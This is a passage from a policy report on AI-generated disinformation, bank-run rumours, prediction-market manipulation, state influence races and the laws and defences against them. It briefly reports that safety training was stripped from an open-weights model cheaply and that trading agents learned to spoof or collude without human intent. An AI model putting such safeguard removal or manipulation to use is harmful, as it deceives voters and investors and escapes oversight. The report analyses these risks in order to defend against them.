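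In July 2025 the FBI reported that complaints about a version of this fraud that uses online investment clubs had risen by at least 300% in a year. It did not measure how much of the rise was due to AI. Many deepfake investment frauds don't move market prices, because the victims send their money to a fake trading site that never buys shares.

### Rumours about banks

A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. If enough depositors withdraw their money, the bank has to sell assets to pay them, perhaps at a loss, and the losses frighten more depositors. A denial may therefore come too late to undo the damage.

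In a test in early 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to write fake headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that money in banks was not safe, then showed them to UK bank customers. Tech Monitor reports that, of 500 people polled, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely.

Researchers in a UK study projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move their money. That figure matches everyone who answered "extremely likely" plus about a quarter of those who answered "somewhat likely". At an average balance of £8,267, they would withdraw about £3.3 million. The estimate rises to about £10 million if people share the posts, as roughly 80% said they were likely to, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Reuters' *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank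 runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports the study's headline figure that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million of deposits.

This is probably far too high. Participants were asked to look at the fakes, whereas most people scroll past adverts, and people who say they would move their savings may not do so. Suppose one in 20 people who were shown the advert read it, and one in ten of those who said they would move their money did so. Then 1,000 adverts would lead two people to move their savings, about £17,000 in total, or £500 for each pound spent on advertising. Those fractions are guesses, and the study offers no better ones because it did not measure withdrawals. Deposit insurance should also calm many customers, since it covered £85,000 per person at each UK bank at the time, about ten times the average balance in the calculation.

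Past bank runs show that the danger is real. In 2019 customers queued at branches of Britain's Metro Bank after false rumours spread on WhatsApp. In 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours, though the bank had genuine losses and most of its deposits were uninsured. AI-generated rumours would probably do the most harm to a bank that was already weak, whose denials would also be the least convincing.

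### Betting on elections

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 45 cents implies a chance of about 45%. Someone who wants a candidate to look strong can buy contracts on that candidate winning and hope that journalists and donors notice the price. The buyer may be willing to lose money on the bet, just as a campaign spends money on adverts.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made trades that moved prices in random directions across 817 prediction markets. The effects faded but were still visible after 60 days, far longer than any false headline has kept the S&P 500 up. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, more trading and an outside estimate of the probability, all of which a presidential election has and a mayoral race may lack.

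Suspicious bets on presidential elections have been hard to interpret. In 2012 one trader on the Intrade exchange placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign and lost about $4 million, according to the economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi. He may have wanted to keep Romney's chances looking respectable, or he may have been wrong about the race. In 2024 a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump through several accounts on Polymarket and won. Many people had suspected manipulation, but Polymarket said it had found none.

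The same false information could influence an election and manipulate a market. When a deepfake announced that Catherine Connolly was withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election, anyone who believed it had a reason to sell contracts on her victory. If the price had fallen from 90 cents to 60, the video's makers could have bought 10,000 contracts for $6,000 and collected $10,000 when she won. Unlike the trader with the forged takeover, they would not have had to sell before the denial. Nobody has shown that they placed any bets.

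It's less clear that a manipulated price would win votes. In experiments by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, people who saw a forecast with a clear favourite were less likely to vote. A campaign that pushed its candidate's price too high might keep her supporters at home.

### Why a state might do it

A government with no interest in profit might still want to frighten a rival's investors during a military crisis, keep the rival's officials busy with denials or raise the rival's borrowing costs. But a market fall that reverses in ten minutes does little damage to an economy, so a state that wanted lasting harm would do better to target a weak bank.

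A state that uses false information to push down a market can also lose money on what it owns there. China held about $700 billion of US government bonds in late 2025, so a lasting 1% fall in their price would cost it about $7 billion. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, wrote in 2010 that Russia had suggested to China that they both sell their bonds in two American mortgage companies to force an expensive rescue. He wrote that China refused, and Russia denied the story. A state that sanctions have already cut off from Western markets has less to lose, so it would be less restrained.

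None of the cases above has been publicly attributed to a state that was trying to move a market. The 2013 post comes closest. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility, and American prosecutors later charged three alleged members over its wider hacking campaign. Neither the claim nor the charges established that the Syrian government ordered the post to make share prices fall. RT shared the Pentagon picture, but who made it remains unknown. In November 2026 pro-China accounts spread fabricated audio about a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang, meet Bollywood. AI parody clips of Nvidia ex-boss spark titters* reports neither a link to the Chinese government nor any effect on the company's shares.

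A state operation might also be harder to trace than a fraud. The FCA could use trading records to look for Woolcott because he had bought shares. A government that wanted only panic could publish the false report without trading.

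## Whether states are racing to match each other

When two governments build the same tool at the same time, they may be responding to each other, or each may have its own reasons. An outsider may not be able to tell which. A simple game-theory model helps separate the two cases.

### A game with two states

Two states each decide whether to build an AI tool to influence the other's public. The tool's effect, e, ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1.

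- If neither builds, both get 0.
- If one builds, it gains 4e and pays 1 for the tool, so it ends with 4e − 1. Its target loses 4e.
- If both build, the gains and losses cancel. Each pays 1 for its tool and loses 1 more, which stands for retaliation and damaged public trust, so each ends with −2.

The numbers are invented. The variable e compares the value the government places on what the tool achieves with what the tool costs, and is not a share of votes. At e = 0.25, a state that builds the tool alone just breaks even. The table shows how much better or worse off a state is if it builds the tool than if it doesn't.

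| Effect e | If the rival refrains (4e − 1) | If the rival builds (4e − 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | −1.6 | Neither builds |
| 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | Each wants to be the only builder |
| 0.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 | Both build and end with −2 |

The result changes at e = 0.25 and again at e = 0.5. Between those values, a state that builds first and lets its rival know keeps its advantage, because the rival would lose more by following. Above 0.5, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building regardless of what the other does, but both end with −2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither built.

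In this game, a rival's tool always reduces a state's gain from building by exactly 1. Even when both states build, neither does so because the other did, since the tool works on foreign voters and does not protect the builder's own. A state that has built still loses 4e to its rival's tool, and a government that wanted nothing from foreign voters would not build at any value of e.

The claim that rivals force a state to build therefore depends on a benefit that the game leaves out, such as deterrence. Suppose that matching might persuade the rival to stop if the second state stops too, so that the second state loses only the 1 it spent. Matching is then the better choice if the chance of persuading the rival is above 40% at e = 0.4, or above 80% at e = 0.3.

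AI may also have reduced the cost of influence more than it has increased its effect. If the tool costs 0.2 instead of 1, the two thresholds fall to 0.05 and 0.3, so governments might build tools that barely work. Governments might also misjudge the effect. If both believe e is 0.6 when it is really 0.1, both build and both end with −2, the full loss from a race, even though the tool is weak.

### Telling a shield from a weapon

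Jervis argues that the security dilemma almost disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others. His clearest examples are barriers, such as Russia's railways, whose wider gauge than its neighbours' hampered an invader's trains and threatened no one. Software that finds false accounts is similar, because a government can't use it to influence people abroad, and improving it harms a rival only if that rival is running false accounts.

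Diplomats between the world wars argued over whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that many weapons fall in between, but thinks that some cases are clear. He writes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. He also notes that France would not have needed tanks in 1940 if Germany had had none, whereas Germany needed them even against a France without tanks. Networks of false personas look offensive by both tests, since they depend on concealment and would be useful against a rival that had none.

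The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is less useful for software than for tanks. Jervis values it partly because it gives states warning, since offensive weapons usually take a long time to build and are hard to hide. But an agency can rent a language model and set up personas within days, and a government that sees no personas can't conclude that its rival has none. Jervis considers the situation most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If voters are hard to sway, defenders have the advantage, and secrecy about the tools matters much less.

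### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models another kind of race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and failure is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

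The teams also have a level of enmity, where 0 means a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 means a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where capability varies between 0 and 2, so dropping all safety can make up for half of the widest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
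|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that enmity between teams and extra teams both raise the risk, though extra teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close does so to stay ahead.

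The model isn't evidence that anyone is compelled to race, because its teams have already entered and choose only how careful to be. It also assumes a prize for finishing first and a disaster that hurts everybody. Influence campaigns fit neither assumption, since a state that starts a year after its rival can still reach the same voters, and a botched campaign mostly embarrasses whoever ran it. Haste could still do harm, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned The Intercept, because outsiders can hijack AI agents and use them for other purposes. Better information would probably have the opposite effect from the one in the model, since governments that learned how little a propaganda tool achieved would have less reason to build it.

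### Which state moved first

If rivals' moves force states to build weapons, a state should act after its rival does, give the rival's move as a reason, and build a similar weapon. The record of five governments only partly fits this pattern.

The American military was early to online influence operations. DiResta's *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) traces the Pentagon's foreign-language news sites to a Special Operations Command programme launched around 2008 for readers in the Middle East, Central Asia and South Asia. The Russian-backed Internet Research Agency began targeting American politics in 2014, according to Salon's *The next election could be less secure* (2026), and Oxford Analytica dates the discovery of Chinese operations on Western platforms to around 2017. Congress nominally ended the American programme's funding in 2014, but the sites reappeared under new names. In 2022 researchers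 exposed covert accounts promoting some of them, and new sites appeared from 2023.

Rivals do shape what these newer sites publish. One of them, Entorno Diario, was aimed at Latin America. About 70% of the 553 articles DiResta recovered from it mentioned China or Chinese entities, none of them favourably. A check of 42 articles found only one major factual error, so the slant came from which stories the site chose and how it framed them. The site had few followers, but its Spanish-language posts on X drew more than 56 million views, apparently because somebody paid to promote them. DiResta links the network to the Pentagon through shared code and a contractor's advertising account, but says this does not prove who commissioned or edited the articles.

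American interest in AI for this work also predates ChatGPT. The Intercept quotes General Richard Clarke, then head of Special Operations Command, saying in 2020 that the military would need AI tools for "information ops". In 2023 the command asked suppliers for deepfake technology, according to Futurism. The command's wish list, which The Intercept published in 2025, included teams of AI agents, each with a specialised role, that could answer posts, write source material for friendly posts to cite, and rehearse campaigns on simulated populations. The command cited the speed of online debate as its reason, whereas Marcellino's argument about Chinese and Russian campaigns came from outside the command.

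American officials were watching China by then. In February 2024 a congressional commission heard a RAND researcher's testimony, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024). But Chinese work doesn't look like a response to the Pentagon either. The Diplomat describes a blueprint by Li Bicheng, a Chinese military-affiliated researcher, for AI personas that would post mostly about daily life and occasionally slip in propaganda. It dates from 2019, the year before Clarke's remarks.

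China's influence industry grew out of the Communist Party's fear of its own public. Ohlberg reports that by 2009 GoLaxy was selling a system for monitoring public opinion, and that it used the previous year's contaminated milk powder scandal as an example of what the system could help contain. The market expanded after a 2016 directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to public anger online. Firms then turned to Western platforms, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use them, so even officials in minor cities wanted them watched, and partly because Beijing regards them as an arena in its competition with the West. Only the second reason involves rivalry with other states. GoLaxy called "intelligent propaganda" a tool of great-power struggle in an internal analysis, but a company that sells to the military has reason to use such language.

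Russian leaders have said that the West moved first. When Russians protested against a disputed parliamentary election in December 2011, Vladimir Putin accused Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, of giving the protesters a signal. Russia's information security doctrine of December 2016 lists foreign psychological influence on its population as a threat. Putin may well have believed his accusation. Jervis describes a similar outlook in the Austrian statesman Metternich, who claimed a duty to supervise the politics of the Italian states because a false step there might disturb their neighbours. But Clinton had openly criticised an election, while Russia went on to run a covert operation inside another country's politics, so this is a poor example of matching even if Putin was sincere. The operation was also staffed by paid people, long before language models could do the job.

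The European Union and Taiwan have openly responded to rivals, but the measures they have made public are defensive. In March 2015 European leaders called for action against Russian disinformation, and the EU's diplomatic service set up a task force that catalogues and rebuts false stories. The EU banned the broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2025 the European Commission presented a "Democracy Shield", which includes a centre for sharing warnings. Citing concern about China, Taiwan passed a law against foreign infiltration at the end of 2019 and opened a centre for research on cognitive warfare in its Investigation Bureau in early 2024. Taiwan has matched China before, when both sides aimed propaganda loudspeakers across the strait for decades. In September 2024 Beijing accused Taiwan's military cyber command of running a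 hacking group that spread anti-Beijing messages, which Taiwan denied.

The clearest known case of matching took place in Africa. In December 2020 Facebook removed two Russian networks of fake accounts and one linked to people in the French military, which had been competing for readers in countries including the Central African Republic. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, judged that the French effort was partly a reaction to Facebook's exposure of Russian trolls in Africa the year before. The fake accounts on each side denounced the other's as fake. Matching makes the most sense when states compete for the same foreign public, as they did here, but neither side attracted much of an audience, and both governments seem to have got almost nothing for their money.

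### Cutting the offices that watched rivals

The United States also built defences in response to a rival. After Russia's interference in 2016, it created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018. That same year, the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command formed a joint task force, later called the Election Security Group. The group went beyond defence, according to *US cyber team hasn't been activated yet to protect midterm elections from foreign meddling* (Lyngaas, 2026), overseeing operations against Iranian hackers in 2020 and against Russian companies that sent propaganda to American voters in 2024.

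Washington then dismantled much of this while rivals were using more AI. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, under President Biden, because Congress did not renew its mandate. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation* reports that the department put all 40 staff on leave and had already dismissed about 80 contractors. Two months later OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, that used its models to write posts for and against Trump's closing of the US foreign aid agency.

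In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls it the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign influence operations. The administration also stopped funding a network that election offices used to share warnings of attacks. In April 2026 the general in charge of the NSA and Cyber Command told senators that he didn't know whether anyone had set up the Election Security Group for the midterms.

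Officials justified these cuts almost entirely by domestic concerns. Rubio accused his department's office of censorship and waste. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called its predecessor "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). Gabbard said the previous administration had used her centre to justify suppressing speech, and ODNI's *Fact Sheet* presents the change as removing redundant work. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council disputed this in Newsday, saying she was ending the centre "in all but name".

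These cuts count against the view that foreign propaganda forces Washington to respond in kind, because a government trying to match its rivals' campaigns would be expected to keep the people who measured them. Washington gave up much of its ability to detect such campaigns, but the military remained interested in using AI agents to run them. This is close to what the two-state game would predict for a government that wants influence abroad. The cuts may equally reflect a party dispute over censorship rather than any judgement about the foreign threat. Nobody has published an assessment that would settle which explanation is right.

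The administration has since partly reversed course. In spring 2026 Rubio told American embassies to counter foreign propaganda, recruit local influencers and coordinate with the military's psychological operations unit. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, notes that a year earlier Rubio had closed the office best suited to the task. By July CISA was assigning remaining staff as liaisons to the states, but one of its officials told congressional staff that it had lost too many people to give its normal help, according to Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez (2026), in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted as midterms near*. State officials were confident in their own precautions but said they could not reproduce the federal view of threats nationwide.

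In late September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told cyber and intelligence agencies to make election defence a priority, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*. Two weeks later, according to DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026), officials were still describing weaker cooperation between Washington, the states and industry. On the eve of the vote CISA had no plans to repeat the war room and regular press briefings it ran in 2024, and Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be "largely absent". If foreign campaigns were pushing Washington to act, it took more than a year to respond, and its defence was late and partial.

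### The wider race to build AI

The race to build the most capable AI better explains which tools states now use for influence than why they seek it. The American sites, GoLaxy's monitoring system, the Russian troll operation and the EU's task force all existed by 2015, years before ChatGPT. Since then, companies and governments have mainly added language models to work they were already doing. Ohlberg describes Chinese firms building DeepSeek's models into their products while Beijing promotes AI across government through its "AI+" initiative. These firms would adopt better models as they appeared even if no foreign state had used false personas.

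The two explanations predict different timing. If influence agencies are matching one another, spending should rise after a rival's operation is exposed. If they are adopting whatever the AI industry produces, new tools should appear soon after new models do, in countries with and without an active rival. The public record is too thin for a proper test, because military buyers rarely publish what they spend on influence. The available evidence leans towards the second explanation. Clarke was asking for AI before anyone had exposed a rival's AI propaganda system, and GoLaxy's first customers were worried about angry Chinese consumers.

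Governments respond to each other much more visibly over the technology itself. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing their military uses, and China has since put more money into its own chip industry and restricted exports of metals that chipmakers need. The model by Armstrong and colleagues fits that contest better than it fits propaganda, because at least some competitors believe that finishing first matters. A state could stop competing over influence without falling behind in AI, but anyone competing to build the best general models will end up with persuasive ones too.

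## Whether laws, defences and agreements can remove the need to match

A government has less reason to copy a rival's influence tools if it can weaken their effect or persuade the rival to give them up. In the two-state game, a defence that cut the tool's effect from 0.4 to 0.2 would leave neither state with a reason to build. But most of the rules in force in 2026 bind advertisers, platforms and trading firms that work openly, while the operators who worry governments most are abroad and hide their identities.

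### Europe's rules on political adverts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) applies to people who pay for political adverts and companies that make or publish them. Each advert must carry a label that names its sponsor, and a notice must give the cost and the source of the money. Advertisers may use personal data to choose who sees an online advert only if people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. In the last three months before a vote, only EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote in it, and EU companies not controlled from abroad may buy adverts about it. Advertisers must disclose any AI they use to target an advert, but the regulation doesn't make them disclose that AI produced it.

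The ban on foreign buyers relies on buyers' own declarations, so it mainly stops those who declare truthfully. The regulation also exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and false personas are designed to look like people doing that.

Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU before the EU's rules on them took full effect on 10 October 2025. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". The withdrawal went further than the law required. taz's *Plattformmacht und Regulierung* (2026) reports that Meta also blocked adverts by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders.

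Hungary's election of April 2026 tested the new arrangement. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) found that paid influence had moved to undeclared adverts, proxy pages and influencers. One pro-government group launched 183 political adverts on Meta's platforms after the ban, spending at least €200,000. Meta later classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached a large audience, and the group kept resubmitting removed adverts with small changes. A profile using a Russian businessman's photograph spent about €5,000 on adverts that reportedly reached at least 6.8 million users. Hungary has fewer than 10 million people, so that figure may count some users more than once. Hungary still had no working authority to enforce the regulation against sponsors.

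Researchers in Cyprus searched the platforms' advert libraries for the names of all 753 candidates in the parliamentary election of May 2026. The table gives their results, as reported in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026).

| Platform | Political adverts that got past the ban | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | at least 2,457 | under 1% while the adverts were running |
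| TikTok | 887, from 67 advertisers | one advert in the first 220 days |
| Google | 15, from one advertiser | not given |

Nobody knows how many adverts the platforms blocked, so these figures don't show what share got through. But the platforms could have removed more. Within 30 hours of a meeting between the researchers and Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared, compared with a previous single-day record of about four. The monitoring had taken two people about a month each.

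Google checks advertisers' identities, while Meta asked buyers whether an advert was political and did not check whether they were candidates. One candidate went on running adverts after 19 violations. The comparison favours identity checks, though Google's figure may be too low. Liberties points out that when adverts break Google's rules, Google removes them from its public archive, which makes them nearly impossible to study.

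Cyprus also has a national rule against publishing opinion polls in the last week before a vote. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* describes five anonymous operations that ran more than 450 adverts. One operation spread invented poll results in the final days, and some operators replaced their accounts after the platforms acted against them. The rule was clear, but it is hard to enforce against advertisers who can't be identified.

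The platforms' withdrawal may also have helped some parties more than others. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that campaigns for transparency in political advertising, reports that the AfD, a German far-right party, accounted for only 2.75% of the roughly €14 million spent on online political adverts before the 2025 federal election. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD. The group thinks the loss of adverts probably helped shape the result of the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. It doesn't estimate how many votes changed, and Coppock's experiments found that adverts have small effects, which suggests that the change was modest.

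### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers some of what the advertising rules leave out, but a 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, postponed its strictest election rules. The law firms Houthoff (in its publication *AI Act*) and Reed Smith give the current dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including manipulative AI that causes significant harm |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must reveal that they are AI, and users must label deepfakes |
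| 2 December 2026 | Image, audio, video and text generators already on the market must add machine-readable marks |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence votes |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for high-risk systems in the public sector |

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). France, Spain and Poland are due to hold national elections before the new date. A sitting government that already uses a high-risk system will have until 2030 to comply.

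The EU's high-risk category covers systems "intended to be used" to influence an election or how people vote. *Intentionality Unlocked*, published by the European Partnership for Democracy, explains that companies may sell such systems there only after a risk assessment. Software that only helps a campaign organise itself is exempt. An assistant such as ChatGPT probably falls outside the category because its maker intends it for general use, even though millions of people ask it about candidates.

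A campaign that turned a general model into a chatbot for winning votes could take on the maker's legal duties, and would then need technical information from the company that built the model. But under the amended text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to hand over its documentation.

The labelling duties have applied since August 2026, and national authorities can enforce them. It is too early to measure compliance, and research cited by Hackenburg's group suggests that labels may do little even where people comply. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people believed headlines a little less when they were labelled as written by AI, even if the headlines were true. A foreign operator has no reason to add a label, but machine-readable marks from a commercial generator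 could still help platforms if the operator failed to remove them.

### American state laws and free speech

About 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, and not all require a disclaimer, according to NHPR. These laws usually apply to whoever makes or distributes the deepfake. Some conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California responded with two laws. One let people sue over materially deceptive content about elections and required parody to carry a disclaimer in letters as large as the largest text in the video. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls challenged the laws in court.

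In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He found that it burdened humour and criticism along with deception, when the state could have used narrower means or relied on people to rebut false speech. He struck down the second law because a federal statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A narrower rule, such as requiring a readable disclaimer on paid campaign adverts, would have a better chance in court but would not reach anonymous accounts.

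The Wesleyan count includes many AI adverts without a disclaimer, but some of them ran where no law required one, so their number does not measure lawbreaking.

Older laws have sometimes been easier to use. In January 2024 a robocall used an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators traced it to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under rules against falsifying caller numbers. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

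The state laws may now last longer. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the midterm results upended Republican plans for a federal law to override state rules on AI.

Brazil is stricter. In February 2024 its electoral court banned deepfakes in campaign material and required labels on other AI content. Offenders can lose their candidacy or their office. Candidates have much more to lose under these rules than anonymous opponents do, and fake sexual images of women running for office in São Paulo still circulated during that year's local elections.

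### Market rules that depend on intent

American law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". This definition covers Michael Coscia, who planned his spoofing. But an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof, as one did in David Byrd's simulation. If a firm's agent did this, there may be no person who intended it, and courts have no settled way to attribute intent to software.

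The firm may still be responsible. If its surveillance software keeps raising alerts and managers leave the agent running, a prosecutor can argue that they knew what it was doing. A firm that never looked would be harder to convict, so a rule based on knowledge alone gives firms a reason not to look.

European law relies less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason and follows accepted practice. The rule can therefore apply to the owner of a learning agent without proof of intent. One objection is that honest orders can also mislead. A firm that splits a large purchase into small orders hides how much it wants to buy, and one that cancels orders after bad news may look like a spoofer.

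Surveillance software also has trouble telling manipulative trading sessions from honest ones. If one session in 1,000 were manipulative, a detector with the false-alarm rate in Nandi's experiments would flag about 150 honest sessions for each manipulative one, so a regulator could not treat an alert as proof.

In 2018 the lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed a compromise in which the proof of intent that courts require would depend on how the firm used the AI. If people supervised the system closely and understood it, a court would apply the usual test. If a firm let an opaque system act freely, a plaintiff could win by proving negligence or something similar. However, firms would not know in advance how much freedom is too much. Strict liability, under which the owner pays for any distortion regardless of fault, would be clearer, but it could drive out small firms and market makers whose orders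 help everyone else to trade.

Regulators can also require controls instead of judging intentions. EU rules already make firms that trade by algorithm test and monitor their systems, and American brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange. *The Agentic Regulator*, which Byrd co-wrote, proposes four layers of oversight. Software beside each trading model would block bad orders within milliseconds, the firm would collect data from all its models, regulators would run their own agents to look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the rest. The regulators' agents matter most for collusion, because a single firm can't see that its rivals' agents are also holding back. Nobody has tried the whole scheme in a real market. Controls also prevent some ordinary business, as Nandi's experiments showed.

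Tacit collusion may escape even a well-designed ban on manipulation. Competition law on cartels generally requires an agreement or some form of contact between competitors, and the algorithms in Dou's simulations colluded without either.

Forged news is easier to deal with under the law, because someone chose to write it, and British courts convicted Christopher Woolcott without needing a law about AI. Exchanges can also limit the damage without identifying anyone. They pause trading in a large American share for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at a limit, usually 5% above or below its recent average. This gives the company time to deny a false takeover report before more people buy. Trading across the whole American market halts only when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% in a day, so the false tariff report of April 2025 could not have triggered a halt, because it sent prices up.

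### What AI developers restrict

The leading developers disagree about whether persuasion should count among the risks that could delay a model's release. OpenAI listed it as a tracked risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the 2023 policy that sets out which capabilities require extra safeguards. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would instead rely on usage rules, such as its ban on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, with a threshold for models that someone could use to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. Anthropic said in its policy at that time that researchers did not yet understand persuasion well enough to set a threshold for it.

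OpenAI's choice is defensible if persuasion is a problem of everyday misuse that a company can handle by closing accounts one at a time. DeepMind's choice makes more sense if a model's persuasiveness could increase suddenly. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o in the British experiments offers some support for DeepMind's choice.

European rules may matter more than either policy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation of large populations as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Formal enforcement of the underlying duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith.

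None of these policies controls a model after people have downloaded it. The developer can't close an operator's account, read the prompts or withdraw the file. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. A rule for the best commercial models therefore limits an operator only as far as those models persuade better than free ones. The small Llama model that Hackenburg's group trained suggests that operators can close much of that gap.

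A developer could withhold the weights of its most persuasive models, but this would also deny them to small charities and challengers who might use them against richer opponents. Withholding them would work only if developers in every country did the same.

### Detection, identity checks and warnings

Schroeder and colleagues want defences that raise the attacker's costs and the chance of discovery, but they don't expect any technical defence to stop AI swarms completely. Platforms would continuously look for accounts that coordinate in statistically unusual ways, whatever opinions they express, and outsiders would audit the results. Users could choose to see warnings on posts that probably came from a swarm. The researchers accept that attackers will train their agents to imitate real grassroots movements, and that detection systems may mistake real movements for swarms.

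They don't trust platforms to do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also worry that a government could use detection rules to punish platforms it dislikes. Their compromise is to use financial pressure, such as excluding a platform that ignores the rules from app stores or advertising markets.

Identity checks are the defence whose cost to attackers is clearest. In 2025 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published the prices that online sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. The average was about $0.26 for an American account and $4.93 for a Japanese one. At those prices, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost about $2,600 in the United States and $49,300 in Japan. The higher price could deter a small fraudster, but not a state. Stricter checks also harm legitimate users. Schroeder and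 colleagues note that millions of people lack identity documents and that dissidents need anonymity, so they suggest letting people prove they are human without revealing who they are.

Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans and found that fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and sharing by 25%. But somebody has to check each headline before it can be labelled, and a swarm could produce thousands of claims faster than fact-checkers could check them.

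Teaching people in advance to recognise manipulation avoids that problem, but has a smaller effect. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube adverts, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques. General warnings can backfire. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that people warned about deepfakes did not get better at spotting them and became more likely to disbelieve real videos.

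Exposing an influence operation can get its accounts closed and embarrass its sponsor, but there is no comparable measure of how many votes this protects. Private conversations with a persuasive AI are even harder to defend against because fact-checkers don't see them.

Schroeder and colleagues also consider defensive agents that would openly post corrections, with a watermark to show who sent them. They call this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure because a government could use it to promote itself, and they would allow it only under independent oversight. A network of universities, charities and international bodies could instead collect evidence about influence operations and publish it in a common format. This would especially help small countries, which can't afford an intelligence service that watches every platform.

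### What governments agreed in 2026

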